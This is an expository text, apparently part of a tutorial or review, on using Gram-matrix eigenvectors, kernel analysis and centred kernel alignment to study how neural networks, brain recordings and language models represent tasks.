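Label noise spreads evenly, on average, across the eigenvectors because they depend on the inputs and not on the labels. If the noise in each label is independent and has variance s², then its projection uᵢᵀN onto each eigenvector also has variance s², since the squared entries of uᵢ add up to 1. With 1,000 inputs, the first 30 eigenvectors therefore contain on average 3% of the noise, but they may contain almost all of the signal if the kernel suits the task.

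Braun and colleagues call the number of components needed to capture the signal the *relevant dimension*. They estimate it in two ways. The first assumes that the weights z₁ to z_d have one variance and the remaining weights a smaller one, and picks the d that makes the observed weights most likely. The second picks the d with the lowest leave-one-out error, which is the error in predicting each label from all the others. On a two-dimensional classification problem with banana-shaped classes, the test error was lowest with 34 components. Some later components also had sizeable weights, but including them made predictions worse, so those weights were mostly noise.

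The relevant dimension can help explain why a task is hard. Braun and colleagues generated 100 points from a rapidly oscillating sine wave with little noise and 100 from a smooth curve with a lot of noise. The best kernel regression had almost the same relative error on both, about 44%. The method based on two variances estimated the relevant dimension as 50 for the sine wave and 9 for the smooth curve, which suggests that more data would help mainly with the sine wave. With 1,000 points, the error on the sine wave fell to 2.4%. But the estimates are rough for small samples. On the original 100 sine-wave points, the leave-one-out method gave a dimension of 25 instead of 50 and classified much of the signal as noise.

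### Following a task through the layers

Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, used these ideas to study how trained networks transform a task. They repeated the following procedure for the raw input and for the output of each layer:

1. Compute the activation vectors of n labelled inputs at that layer, and use a Gaussian kernel of width σ to build their Gram matrix.
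2. Find the eigenvectors and sort them by eigenvalue.
3. Keep the first d eigenvectors, which give each input d numbers.
4. Fit a linear classifier (logistic regression) that predicts the labels from those d numbers. The classifier has no penalty on large weights, since a small d already keeps it simple.
5. Record the fraction of inputs it gets wrong. Repeat this for several values of σ and call the lowest error e(d).
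6. Plot e(d) against d.

A steeply falling curve means a few components are enough for the task. To bracket the true error, the researchers calculated it both on the images used to fit the classifier, which gives an underestimate, and by two-fold cross-validation, which fits on half the images and tests on the other half.

They used 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 10,000 greyscale photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR, each with ten classes. They trained three kinds of network: one with fully connected layers, one with the same layout but first pretrained on the images without labels, and a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They stopped training each network once its error on the training images reached 2.5%, so that all fitted the data about equally well.

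The main finding was that the curves dropped lower and faster from layer to layer. Class information that was spread over many components in the raw pixels gradually moved into the leading ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because the analysis used the same 10,000 images as the training, and a network that classifies 97.5% of them correctly must separate them by its final layer. Cross-validation doesn't solve this problem, because the network was trained on both halves. The separation is probably weaker on new images, since even after training on the full CIFAR set, the plain network misclassified 48.1% of the test images. The gradualness of the improvement is more informative, because a network could in principle do all the separating in its last layer.

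A network's structure also affected where the improvement happened. With ten components, the plain network already separated the digits in its first layers, while more of the improvement in the pretrained and convolutional networks came in later layers. On the photographs, the plain network improved little before its last layer, while the other two improved over more layers. However, the plain network's layer-by-layer results on MNIST also changed with the learning rate, the training time, the size of the layers and the penalty on large weights. A difference between two architectures under one set of training conditions is therefore weak evidence about the architectures themselves.

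In the most convincing experiment, Montavon and colleagues trained networks only to detect whether an image had been flipped vertically, then measured how well the layers represented the original ten classes. The early layers of the pretrained and convolutional networks represented the classes better than raw pixels did, but the plain network's layers did not. Since these networks never used the class labels, the improvement can't come from memorizing them. Linear probes, which use a layer's whole activation vector instead of its first d components, later became the more common tool for such questions.

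### Comparing networks with the visual cortex

The same procedure works for any system that responds to an image with a list of numbers, including a brain. In *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2013) applied it to electrode recordings from macaque monkeys. The recordings came from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognizing objects, and 128 sites in V4, an earlier stage. They chose kernel analysis partly because its estimates stabilize with a few thousand images, about as many as they could show the animals.

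The images showed objects from seven categories against unrelated backgrounds, with three levels of variation in position, size and viewing angle. The researchers measured squared error, plotted accuracy against the number of components, and summarized each curve by the area under it. With accuracy scaled from 0 to 1, labels unrelated to the representation give an area of about 0.5, because their power is spread evenly over the eigenvectors.

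| Representation | Low variation | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT cortex | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| V4 cortex | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Simple model of early visual cortex | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet (2012 image classifier) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

AlexNet nearly matched IT on images with medium variation and exceeded it on the hardest ones. But the comparison used 4,096 noiseless activations from the network and noisy measurements from a small sample of brain tissue.

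Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, made the comparison fairer. They used 80 recording sites or 80 network activations at a time and added noise to the activations to match the noise in the recordings. They also replaced the cutoff at d with kernel ridge regression, which shrinks the contribution of every eigenvector, especially those with small eigenvalues, and they measured leave-one-out error. After these corrections, only one of the three deep networks they tested, a 2013 model by Zeiler and Fergus, matched IT. The representations ranked similarly when tested with an ordinary linear classifier.

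A network can match IT on this measure and still represent images differently. The Zeiler and Fergus network failed to predict more than 40% of the variance in IT responses that was not due to noise. Kernel analysis with category labels doesn't measure what IT represents about an image besides its category.

### How many examples a task needs

The position of a label in the spectrum also affects how much data is needed to learn it. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, define the *cumulative power* C(ρ) as the share of the label's power in the first ρ eigenfunctions. On a finite sample this is

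C(ρ) = (z₁² + … + z_ρ²) / (z₁² + … + zₙ²)

For "animal", C(1) is 1. For "is a cat", C rises in equal steps from ⅓ to ⅔ to 1. If e(d) is the squared error on the inputs used for the fit and the kernel stays fixed, then e(d)/e(0) = 1 − C(d), so the two curves contain the same information.

Canatar and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to predict the average error of kernel regression after P training examples. Without label noise, their formula is

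error(P) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_ρ a_ρ² · (κ / (κ + Pη_ρ))²

where a_ρ² is the label's power in eigenfunction ρ and η_ρ is its eigenvalue. The numbers κ and γ depend on P, the eigenvalues and the ridge penalty, but not on the label. The squared factor is the fraction of power in each eigenfunction that the model has yet to learn. In the four-input example, dividing the eigenvalues by n gives 4, 1 and 0. When P equals κ, the factor is 0.04 for the animal–vehicle pattern, 0.25 for the size pattern and 1 for the third pattern. The formula applies to large P, so these values only illustrate how it works, but the order is general: kernel regression learns patterns with larger eigenvalues from fewer examples.

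It follows that if one label's C(ρ) is higher than another's at every ρ, for the same kernel and inputs, its relative error will be lower for any number of examples P. This is called *task-model alignment*. If the two curves cross, which label has the lower error may depend on P. Power in eigenfunctions with an eigenvalue of zero can never be learned and acts like label noise, so with a linear kernel, a third of the power in "is a cat" would act as noise. Noise can make the error rise temporarily as examples are added.

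They tested the formula on two MNIST tasks, telling 0 from 1 and telling 8 from 9, using the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but the cumulative power C(ρ) rose faster for 0 and 1, and the error on that task also fell faster. With a Gaussian kernel, MNIST and CIFAR-10 had similar eigenvalues but very different cumulative power. In both comparisons, the eigenvalues alone would not have revealed the difference in difficulty.

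Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues showed in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) that for many common kernels, including the Gaussian, one can predict the eigenvalues without building a Gram matrix. Their rule predicts a pattern's eigenvalue by multiplying the data's variances along the principal directions in that pattern by a constant that depends on the kernel and the number of variances multiplied. A pattern that varies along one direction uses one variance, and a product of two directions uses both. In the four-input example, where the variances are 4 and 1, the rule for a Gaussian kernel with σ = 10 gives 0.152, 0.038 and 0.0015 for the three patterns, which agrees with the eigenvalues in the earlier table.

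They proved the rule in two limiting cases for Gaussian data. Given a polynomial description of the labels, it also predicted the error of kernel regression on CIFAR-5m, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. Ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-5m learned such polynomials in the predicted order, even though their internal features changed during training. The labels' position in the spectrum can also change. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), larger learning rates moved more of the labels' power into the leading eigenvectors of the tangent kernel.

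### How far the answer depends on the kernel

All these measurements depend on both the representation and the kernel. Braun and colleagues showed that the same task appears to have few dimensions and a lot of noise when the Gaussian kernel is too wide, but appears complex and almost free of noise when the kernel is too narrow.

The type of kernel also matters, as results on a data set of DNA sequences showed. The original data coded the four bases A, C, G and T as the numbers 1 to 4, which makes C seem closer to G than A is to T.

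| Kernel | Relevant dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, bases coded as 1 to 4 | 87 | 12.9% |
| Gaussian, bases coded as separate categories | 11 | 7.6% |
| Kernel designed for DNA sequences | 29 | 5.5% |

For the same task, the relevant dimension ranged from 11 to 87 across kernels, and the kernel with the lowest relevant dimension was not the most accurate.

Montavon and colleagues answered this objection by treating the Gaussian kernel as a deliberately simple standard, which assumes only that nearby inputs tend to have the same label. It has no built-in way to handle, say, shifted or partly hidden objects, so if a task becomes simpler for this kernel in later layers, the network must have caused the change. They also chose the best width separately for each d, from three candidates based on the distances between inputs, and reported that the width had little effect. Cadieu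 and colleagues tried 32 widths, from a tenth of the median distance to ten times that distance, and found that the best were close to the median. They add that narrowing the kernel can't by itself produce high accuracy from a simple model, because the main variation in the representation still has to line up with the task.

This largely settles the question of width when comparing layers, but it is a weaker answer to the question of which kernel to use. In the four-input example, "animal" remains in the first eigenvector at σ = 10 and σ = 2, and the eigenvalues become almost equal at σ = 0.5, so narrowing the kernel doesn't create alignment. With the squared inner product, however, the only remaining pattern contrasts cat and truck with dog and car, and "animal" has no component along it. A claim that a task needs ten dimensions at some layer therefore means ten dimensions for a Gaussian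 kernel.

Choosing the best width also corrects only for the overall scale of the layer. Suppose neuron 2's activations become four times as large and the weights applied to them a quarter as large. The network's outputs stay the same, but the size pattern's eigenvalue under the linear kernel rises from 4 to 64, and "animal" moves entirely into the second eigenvector. Rescaling every neuron to the same variance avoids this, but in the four-input example it makes the two eigenvalues equal, so "animal" no longer has a definite place in the order.

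### Tasks outside the leading components

In a more modern network, some useful information lies well outside the leading components. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) studied ResNet-18, a convolutional network that classified 92.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They applied ordinary PCA to the output of each of its eight blocks and trained three simple classifiers on the first d components. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough for 90% of the best accuracy, although they contained only 20% to 40% of the variance.

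In the earlier blocks, two of the classifiers, which compare distances to neighbouring images or to the average of each class, stopped improving after about 100 components. The third, a linear support vector machine, kept improving as the researchers added low-variance components. Harley and colleagues conclude that those components contain meaningful information. This is compatible with the theorem of Braun and colleagues, which applies only when the kernel matches the task, because a linear kernel on an early layer may not match it. Still, a flat stretch in one classifier's error curve does not prove that the remaining components are noise.

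*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in the middle layers of ten language models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. The cause is the very large activations described earlier, which often have little to do with the content of the text. Leaving out the first token reduced that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%. The first eigenvector of a linear kernel on such a layer may therefore reveal almost nothing about a task the model performs well.

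Feature complexity, as well as large outliers, can affect how much of a task lies in the leading eigenvectors. Lampinen (2025) warns in *Representation biases* that networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones, which can bias conclusions from PCA. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) tests whether this happens only because networks learn easy features first. The researchers trained a network on a hard feature until the network had learned it, then introduced an easy one. This narrowed the gap somewhat, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance. A label's position in the spectrum therefore partly reflects how complicated the label is to compute, and a network may reliably compute a property that accounts for little of the variance.

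## What individual eigenvectors of a similarity matrix show

Effective ranks depend only on the eigenvalues, and measuring a label's power requires labels. Without labels, a researcher can interpret an eigenvector by working out what distinguishes the inputs with the highest scores from those with the lowest. Knowing what patterns to expect helps, because eigenvectors look different depending on whether the inputs form groups or lie on a cycle, a line or a tree.

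### Groups of similar inputs

A Gram matrix for three photographs of cats and two of cars might give each photograph a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to others of the same kind and 0 to the rest. Multiplying this matrix by the vector with 1 for each cat and 0 for each car adds up each photograph's similarities to the three cats. The sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 for a cat and 0 for a car, so the vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.6. The vector that marks the cars has eigenvalue 1.8. The other three eigenvalues are all 0.2, and their eigenvectors contrast photographs of the same kind. The drop from 1.8 to 0.2, called an *eigengap*, indicates two groups.

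Centring replaces the two markers with a single contrast, positive for cats and negative for cars. With three groups of equal size, two contrasts would have the same eigenvalue, and a computer could return any mixture of them. But members of the same group have equal scores in every mixture, so plotting the two eigenvectors against each other still shows the groups.

If no similarity exceeds 1, a separate group's eigenvalue can't exceed its number of members, which is one reason rare properties end up far down the spectrum.

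### Finding shortcuts in image classifiers

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used such groups to find classifiers that were right for the wrong reasons. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.

Their method, *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), compares explanations instead of activations. It first computes a heatmap for each image, giving every pixel a relevance score. Working backwards from the output, it divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons feeding into it, in proportion to their contributions, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. SpRAy then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, applies spectral clustering and looks for large gaps between consecutive eigenvalues. Spectral clustering typically uses the graph Laplacian,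 a matrix with each item's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and minus the pairwise similarities elsewhere. Because the similarities are negated, the eigenvectors that mark groups have the smallest eigenvalues instead of the largest.

One of the tested classifiers used Fisher vectors, an older technique, instead of a neural network. Its heatmaps for horse photographs fell into four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other surroundings in another, and on a printed source tag in the other two, one for portrait images and one for landscape. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. It probably formed two groups because it appeared in different places in the resized heatmaps, so the number of groups may differ from the number of cues. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car"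 to "horse".

The researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. SpRAy's more impressive result came from a neural network that did not use the tag. Large eigengaps for its aeroplane heatmaps led them to a group of images where the network relied on the padding that made the images square. They had missed this when inspecting heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which is better evidence of a shortcut than the grouping is.

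*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) notes that nobody can compare the spectra of every class by hand when a data set has many classes, so it uses the eigenvectors to draw two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps instead. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to label groups of images for methods that correct shortcuts. The method worked poorly when the features were complex or some groups were very small, but they knew of no other broadly suitable option except labelling by hand.

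### Groups that only one of two models forms

Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, subtract one model's Gram matrix from another's and examine the eigenvectors of the difference:

Λ = (K₁ − K₂) / n

Suppose one model gives each pair of items from cat, dog, car and truck a similarity of 1 if they are both animals or both vehicles, and 0 otherwise, while another model does the same for size. Then Λ has eigenvalues 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. The eigenvector for 0.5 separates animals from vehicles, which only the first model distinguishes, and the eigenvector for −0.5 separates the sizes, which only the second distinguishes. Any pattern with the same weight in both models cancels out.

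They also prove a more general result. Take a set of inputs that the first model keeps apart from the rest, with similarities across the boundary that have a total size of at most ε₁ (the square root of the sum of their squares, after dividing by n). Suppose the second model groups the set only weakly, so that the largest eigenvalue of its own block, divided by n, is at most ε₂. If an eigenvalue of Λ exceeds every eigenvalue of the block of Λ for the remaining inputs by at least γ, the part of its eigenvector outside the set has length at most

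2√(ε₁² + ε₂) / γ

The guarantee can be weak. Suppose the set is a tenth of the data, and the first model gives members of the set a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to everything else. If the second model gives them a similarity of only 0.01 to each other, ε₂ is about 0.001 and γ is at most about 0.1. The bound is then about 0.63, which allows 40% of the eigenvector's squared length to fall outside the set, so the inputs still need to be checked.

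In one experiment, researchers printed words over photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The leading eigenvectors showed that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, grouped the photographs by the printed word, while DINOv2, trained on images alone, grouped them by what was pictured. With photographs of dogs, DINOv2 grouped by breed and CLIP by pose. The researchers used a Gaussian kernel and chose bandwidths that made the two models' largest eigenvalues nearly equal, because a difference in overall scale could otherwise look like a difference in grouping.

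Jalali and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty on the largest absolute eigenvalue of Λ. The ImageNet accuracy of a simple classifier using CLIP's representations rose from 67.2% to 73.9%, compared with 79.0% for DINOv2. The eigenvectors evidently reflected differences that mattered for classification. However, they acknowledge that the method can only find groups that appear in the leading eigenvectors.

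### Waves from cycles and lines

Some similarity matrices have no separate groups. Suppose the similarity between two months depends only on how many months apart they are, counting the shorter way around the year. Each row of the Gram matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place. Matrices like this are called *circulant*, and their eigenvectors can be chosen to be sines and cosines.

To see why, let c(m) be the similarity between months m steps apart, and give month i the score cos(ai), where a = 2πk/12 for a whole number k. Multiplying by the Gram matrix gives month i the sum of c(m)·cos(a(i + m)) over all steps m. Since

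cos(a(i + m)) = cos(ai)·cos(am) − sin(ai)·sin(am)

and c(m) = c(−m), the sine terms cancel. What remains is the original score multiplied by

λₖ = Σₘ c(m)·cos(2πkm/12)

The same argument works for sin(ai) and gives the same eigenvalue. The waves therefore come in sine and cosine pairs that share an eigenvalue, except for the constant pattern and the fastest wave, which alternates in sign from month to month.

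If the similarity between months halves with every month of separation, the constant eigenvector has eigenvalue 2.95, the pair that completes one cycle a year has eigenvalue 1.98 for each eigenvector, and the pair that completes two has 0.98 for each. Plotting the two eigenvectors of the yearly pair against each other puts the months in order around a circle. Because these two eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, the circle can be rotated freely. One eigenvector might contrast January with July, but it could equally well contrast April with October, so neither eigenvector should be interpreted as a feature for a particular season.

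Years in history lie on a line, not a cycle. If similarity falls exponentially with separation, the eigenvectors are still waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave mostly rises from one end to the other. The next is an arch that separates the middle from both ends, and plotting the two together gives a horseshoe. The arch doesn't represent a second property, such as being mid-century, because the inputs differ only in their position along the line.

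### Deriving the waves from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes in language models back to how often words occur near each other. They start with word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a single fixed vector. Earlier work had shown that word2vec approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

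M_ij = (P_ij − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(P_ij + PᵢPⱼ)

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ is the frequency of word i. An entry is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. If the vectors have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, the Gram matrix of the word vectors equals M. So if M depends only on the interval between two months, the vectors must form waves, and the slowest waves give a circle.

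They also assumed that M falls exponentially with distance, with a range σ, as it roughly does for months and years. The variance along a wave is then proportional to 2σ / (1 + σ²k²), where k is now the wave's frequency. Low-frequency waves have the most variance, so they come first in the spectrum.

They tested this on word vectors from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The derivation correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves in the Wikipedia vectors, and Gemma's activations had very similar shapes. It usually didn't predict the absolute scale, because about half of M's eigenvalues are negative and the Gram matrix of real vectors can't have negative eigenvalues. The evidence is mostly plots. The researchers computed the Wikipedia vectors directly from M's eigenvectors, without running word2vec,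 so the Wikipedia comparison mainly tests the assumption about word counts. The match with Gemma is more informative because its training doesn't explicitly factorize M.

Some of the exceptions are reasons for caution when interpreting eigenvectors. "May" was out of place among the months in the Wikipedia vectors because it is also a verb, and it was out of place in Gemma too until the prompt made clear that the word was a month. The curve for years had kinks around the two world wars. For US states, most of Gemma's leading eigenvectors varied smoothly across the map, but the first one picked out states whose names take two tokens, such as New York. The researchers left that eigenvector out of the comparison with geography.

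They also removed the effect of months occurring near each other by setting the 144 entries of M for pairs of months to zero. With 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months (leaving out "May") still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December", and "beach" near "August". The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves, and the gaps between them, grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing those 144 entries barely affects the eigenvectors. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but number words were not.

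### Branches of a tree

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same approach to taxonomies. They measure the distance d between two words as the number of links separating them in WordNet, a database that links each concept to more general ones. On average, M falls roughly exponentially with d, and their fitted curve is 1.967·exp(−1.235d).

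Consider a small tree in which "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Applying the fitted curve to these seven words gives the following leading eigenvectors, before centring:

| Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | All seven words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | Plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish |
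| 1.80 | Flower against tree |
| 1.80 | Bird against fish |
| 1.73 | Organism against the four most specific words |

Nava and Wyart prove that this organization holds for symmetric trees in general. Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves every distance unchanged, so each eigenvector can be chosen either to be equal across each level of the tree or to contrast the two sides of one branching. A contrast is zero outside its own part of the tree because any word outside is equally far from matching words on both sides, so their contributions cancel. The main contrast at a higher branching never has a smaller eigenvalue than the main contrast at a lower one, so the broad divisions come first.

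### When branches mix

The flower–tree and bird–fish contrasts have the same eigenvalue, so a computer may return their sum and difference instead. The sum groups flower with bird and tree with fish. Anyone interpreting this eigenvector alone would look for a feature shared by flowers and birds that explains the grouping, but there isn't one. The two-dimensional space spanned by the sum and difference is still meaningful because it contains both original contrasts. One way to separate them is to repeat the analysis with only the plant words, which removes the bird–fish contrast.

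The pair at 1.80 is also only 0.07 above the contrast at 1.73, so a little noise could mix all three. The plant–animal eigenvector is much more stable because the nearest other eigenvalue is 0.76 away. By a standard theorem that Nava and Wyart use, if the noise added to the Gram matrix has no eigenvalue larger than 0.1 in absolute value, this eigenvector rotates by at most about 8 degrees.

They therefore compare the spaces spanned by the top k eigenvectors, not individual eigenvectors:

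g(k) = ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖² / k

Here the columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are the leading k eigenvectors of the measured and predicted matrices, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 when the two sets of eigenvectors span the same space. In the seven-word tree, if one matrix has the pure contrasts as eigenvectors and the other has their sum and difference, g(4) is 1 but g(3) is only 0.83, because k = 3 includes only one of the two tied eigenvectors. A dip in the score at a single k may therefore not reflect a real difference between the matrices.

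Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words under each of 21 general concepts. The alignment was well above the shuffled-word baselines for word2vec-style vectors and for Gemma 2B's *unembeddings*, the fixed vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. It was much weaker, though still above the baselines, for activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model. They tested only one layer of each model and gave it each word without a sentence, so other layers or prompts might show a stronger pattern. So far, the evidence for tree-shaped eigenvectors in language models comes mainly from unembeddings.

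A split between plants and animals also doesn't show that a model has a special mechanism for taxonomy. Other researchers had proposed that a model's vector for "bird" should equal its vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement, so that changing the kind of animal wouldn't affect whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly perpendicular refinements in Gemma, but they also found them in vectors calculated only from the fitted curve. Word statistics are therefore enough to produce the pattern, whether or not the model uses it.

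### Training a network to reproduce chosen eigenvectors

With language models, researchers have to infer which similarities shaped the representation. Molin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *World Modeling Through Spectral Alignment*, chose the similarities themselves. They worked on world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions, and trained encoders that turn images of simulated robots into vectors. A *teacher kernel* specified how similar any two images should be:

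k(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)/σ)

In one version, d was the distance between the full physical states of the two scenes. In others, it compared either depth measurements alone or proprioception alone, meaning the robot's readings of its own body. The researchers centred the teacher's Gram matrix, kept at most 128 eigenvectors and replaced the eigenvalues with their rescaled square roots so that a few large ones would not dominate. Training then minimized the squared difference between this matrix and the encoder's centred Gram matrix, along with the error in predicting the next state.

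They prove that the squared difference is zero only if the encoder's vectors match the teacher's eigenvector scores, up to a rotation and the length of each vector. They also trained linear probes to predict each teacher eigenvector from the encoder's output, because real encoders don't reach zero. The leading eigenvectors were the easiest to recover, and accuracy fell for those with smaller eigenvalues. The training objective should produce this pattern, since leaving out an eigenvector adds the square of its target eigenvalue to the loss. The average R², where 1 means perfect prediction, was 0.965 for the physical-state teacher, 0.987 for proprioception and 0.992 for depth. These averages weight each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the weaker ones have little effect on them.

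An encoder could score high on recovering the teacher's eigenvectors and still fail to represent parts of the scene. With the physical-state teacher, probes predicted a cube's position with an R² of 0.96 and a drawer's with an R² of 0.99. With the proprioception teacher, which left out both objects, R² fell to 0.08 for the cube and 0.01 for the drawer.

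## Comparing two networks through their Gram matrices

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron rarely works, because they can have different numbers of neurons, and even networks with the same architecture arrange their neurons differently after separate training runs. Their Gram matrices are easier to compare because, if both networks process the same inputs, matching entries describe the same pair of inputs. The usual measure of similarity between the matrices is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which ranges from 0 to 1. With linear kernels, CKA equals the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since the 1970s.

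### CKA and its spectral form

Let K and L be the two centred Gram matrices. CKA multiplies each entry of K by the matching entry of L, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of the two matrices:

CKA(K, L) = Σₐᵦ KₐᵦLₐᵦ / (‖K‖·‖L‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each treated as a long list of numbers. L can come from labels instead of a second network, in which case CKA measures how well a kernel suits a task.

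To see what the score depends on, write K as the sum of the terms λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ and L as the sum of the terms μⱼvⱼvⱼᵀ. For one eigenvector u of K and one eigenvector v of L, the products of matching entries add up to

Σₐᵦ (uₐuᵦ)(vₐvᵦ) = (Σₐ uₐvₐ)(Σᵦ uᵦvᵦ) = (u·v)²

This is the squared overlap of the two eigenvectors. It is 1 if they are the same pattern (or exact opposites) and 0 if they are perpendicular. Adding up all the pairs gives the spectral form that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) present in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*:

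CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²)

In the four-input example, the eigenvalues are 16 and 4, and in the version with tied eigenvalues both are 4. The eigenvectors match, so CKA is (16·4 + 4·4) / (√272·√32) = 80/93.3, or about 0.86. The table also compares the original with three other representations.

| Second representation | Animal–vehicle eigenvalue | Size eigenvalue | CKA with the original |
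|---|---|---|---|
| All activations doubled | 64 | 16 | 1 |
| Animal–vehicle pattern only | 16 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Tied eigenvalues | 4 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Size pattern only | 0 | 4 | 0.24 |

A representation that has lost all information about size scores 0.97, while one that keeps both properties in different proportions scores only 0.86. This happens because eigenvalues enter the formula as products. The animal–vehicle pattern has 80% of the variance but 94% of the sum of squared eigenvalues (256 of 272). CKA therefore mostly compares the leading eigenvectors, and two networks can score close to 1 while differing completely in those with small eigenvalues.

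### Which differences the score ignores

Rotating all of a layer's activation vectors in the same way leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, so it can't affect CKA. Multiplying them all by the same number doesn't affect CKA either, because the division in CKA cancels the factor. Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA, as in the tied version, which is the original with neuron 1's activations halved.

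That choice is debatable, because the next layer could double its weights on neuron 1 and compute exactly what it did before. Older measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are unchanged by any invertible linear map. One version averages the squared overlaps without weighting them by eigenvalues and gives the original and tied versions a perfect score of (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against similarity measures that are unchanged by invertible linear maps. First, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and no input's activation vector is a linear combination of the others, then an invertible linear map can turn it into any other such layer. These measures therefore give every pair of such layers the same score, whatever the networks have learned. Second, they argue that the variance along a direction carries information, because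 gradient descent tends to learn high-variance directions first and networks trained from different random starting weights end up with similar large principal components.

The first argument is decisive for wide layers and small samples, but the second has exceptions. Multiplying neuron 2's activations by four and dividing the weights on them by four, as in the earlier example, doesn't change the network's outputs, yet CKA between the two versions is only 0.47. So a low CKA doesn't prove that two networks compute different things.

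### Matching layers across training runs

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they used the measures to find the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was the layer in the same position, which is plausibly the right match.

| Measure | Correct matches |
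|---|---|
| CKA, linear kernel | 99.3% |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.8 or 0.4 of the median distance | 99.3%, 99.1% |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the division by ‖K‖·‖L‖ | 22.2% |
| Five variants of CCA | 1.4% to 15.1% |

This result made CKA the standard tool, but its advantage was specific to that kind of network. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well, and a CCA variant was among the best.

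The researchers also found that the Gram matrices of two trained copies acted alike only on eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. The last layer before the output had about ten of these, matching the number of classes in CIFAR-10. So the copies may have reliably shared little more there than the division into classes.

### Blocks of nearly identical layers

CKA can also compare layers within one network. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) compared every pair of layers in ResNets, which are convolutional networks with connections that skip over layers. In very wide or very deep networks, the heatmap of CKA values contained a large bright square, meaning that many consecutive layers had almost the same representation. They called this *block structure*. It also appeared in narrower networks trained on less data, so it depends on a network's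 capacity relative to its data.

Deleting parts of the network inside a block barely reduced accuracy, which gives some support to the interpretation that the block's layers are redundant. Oddly, though, the layers in one network's block closely resembled each other but bore little resemblance to those in the block of a second network that differed only in its random seed.

The spectral form helped to explain this. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest in both layers, all the other terms become negligible and

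CKA ≈ (u₁·v₁)²

Nguyen and colleagues found that all the layers in a block shared the same dominant principal component. When they removed it from the activations, the block nearly vanished from the heatmap.

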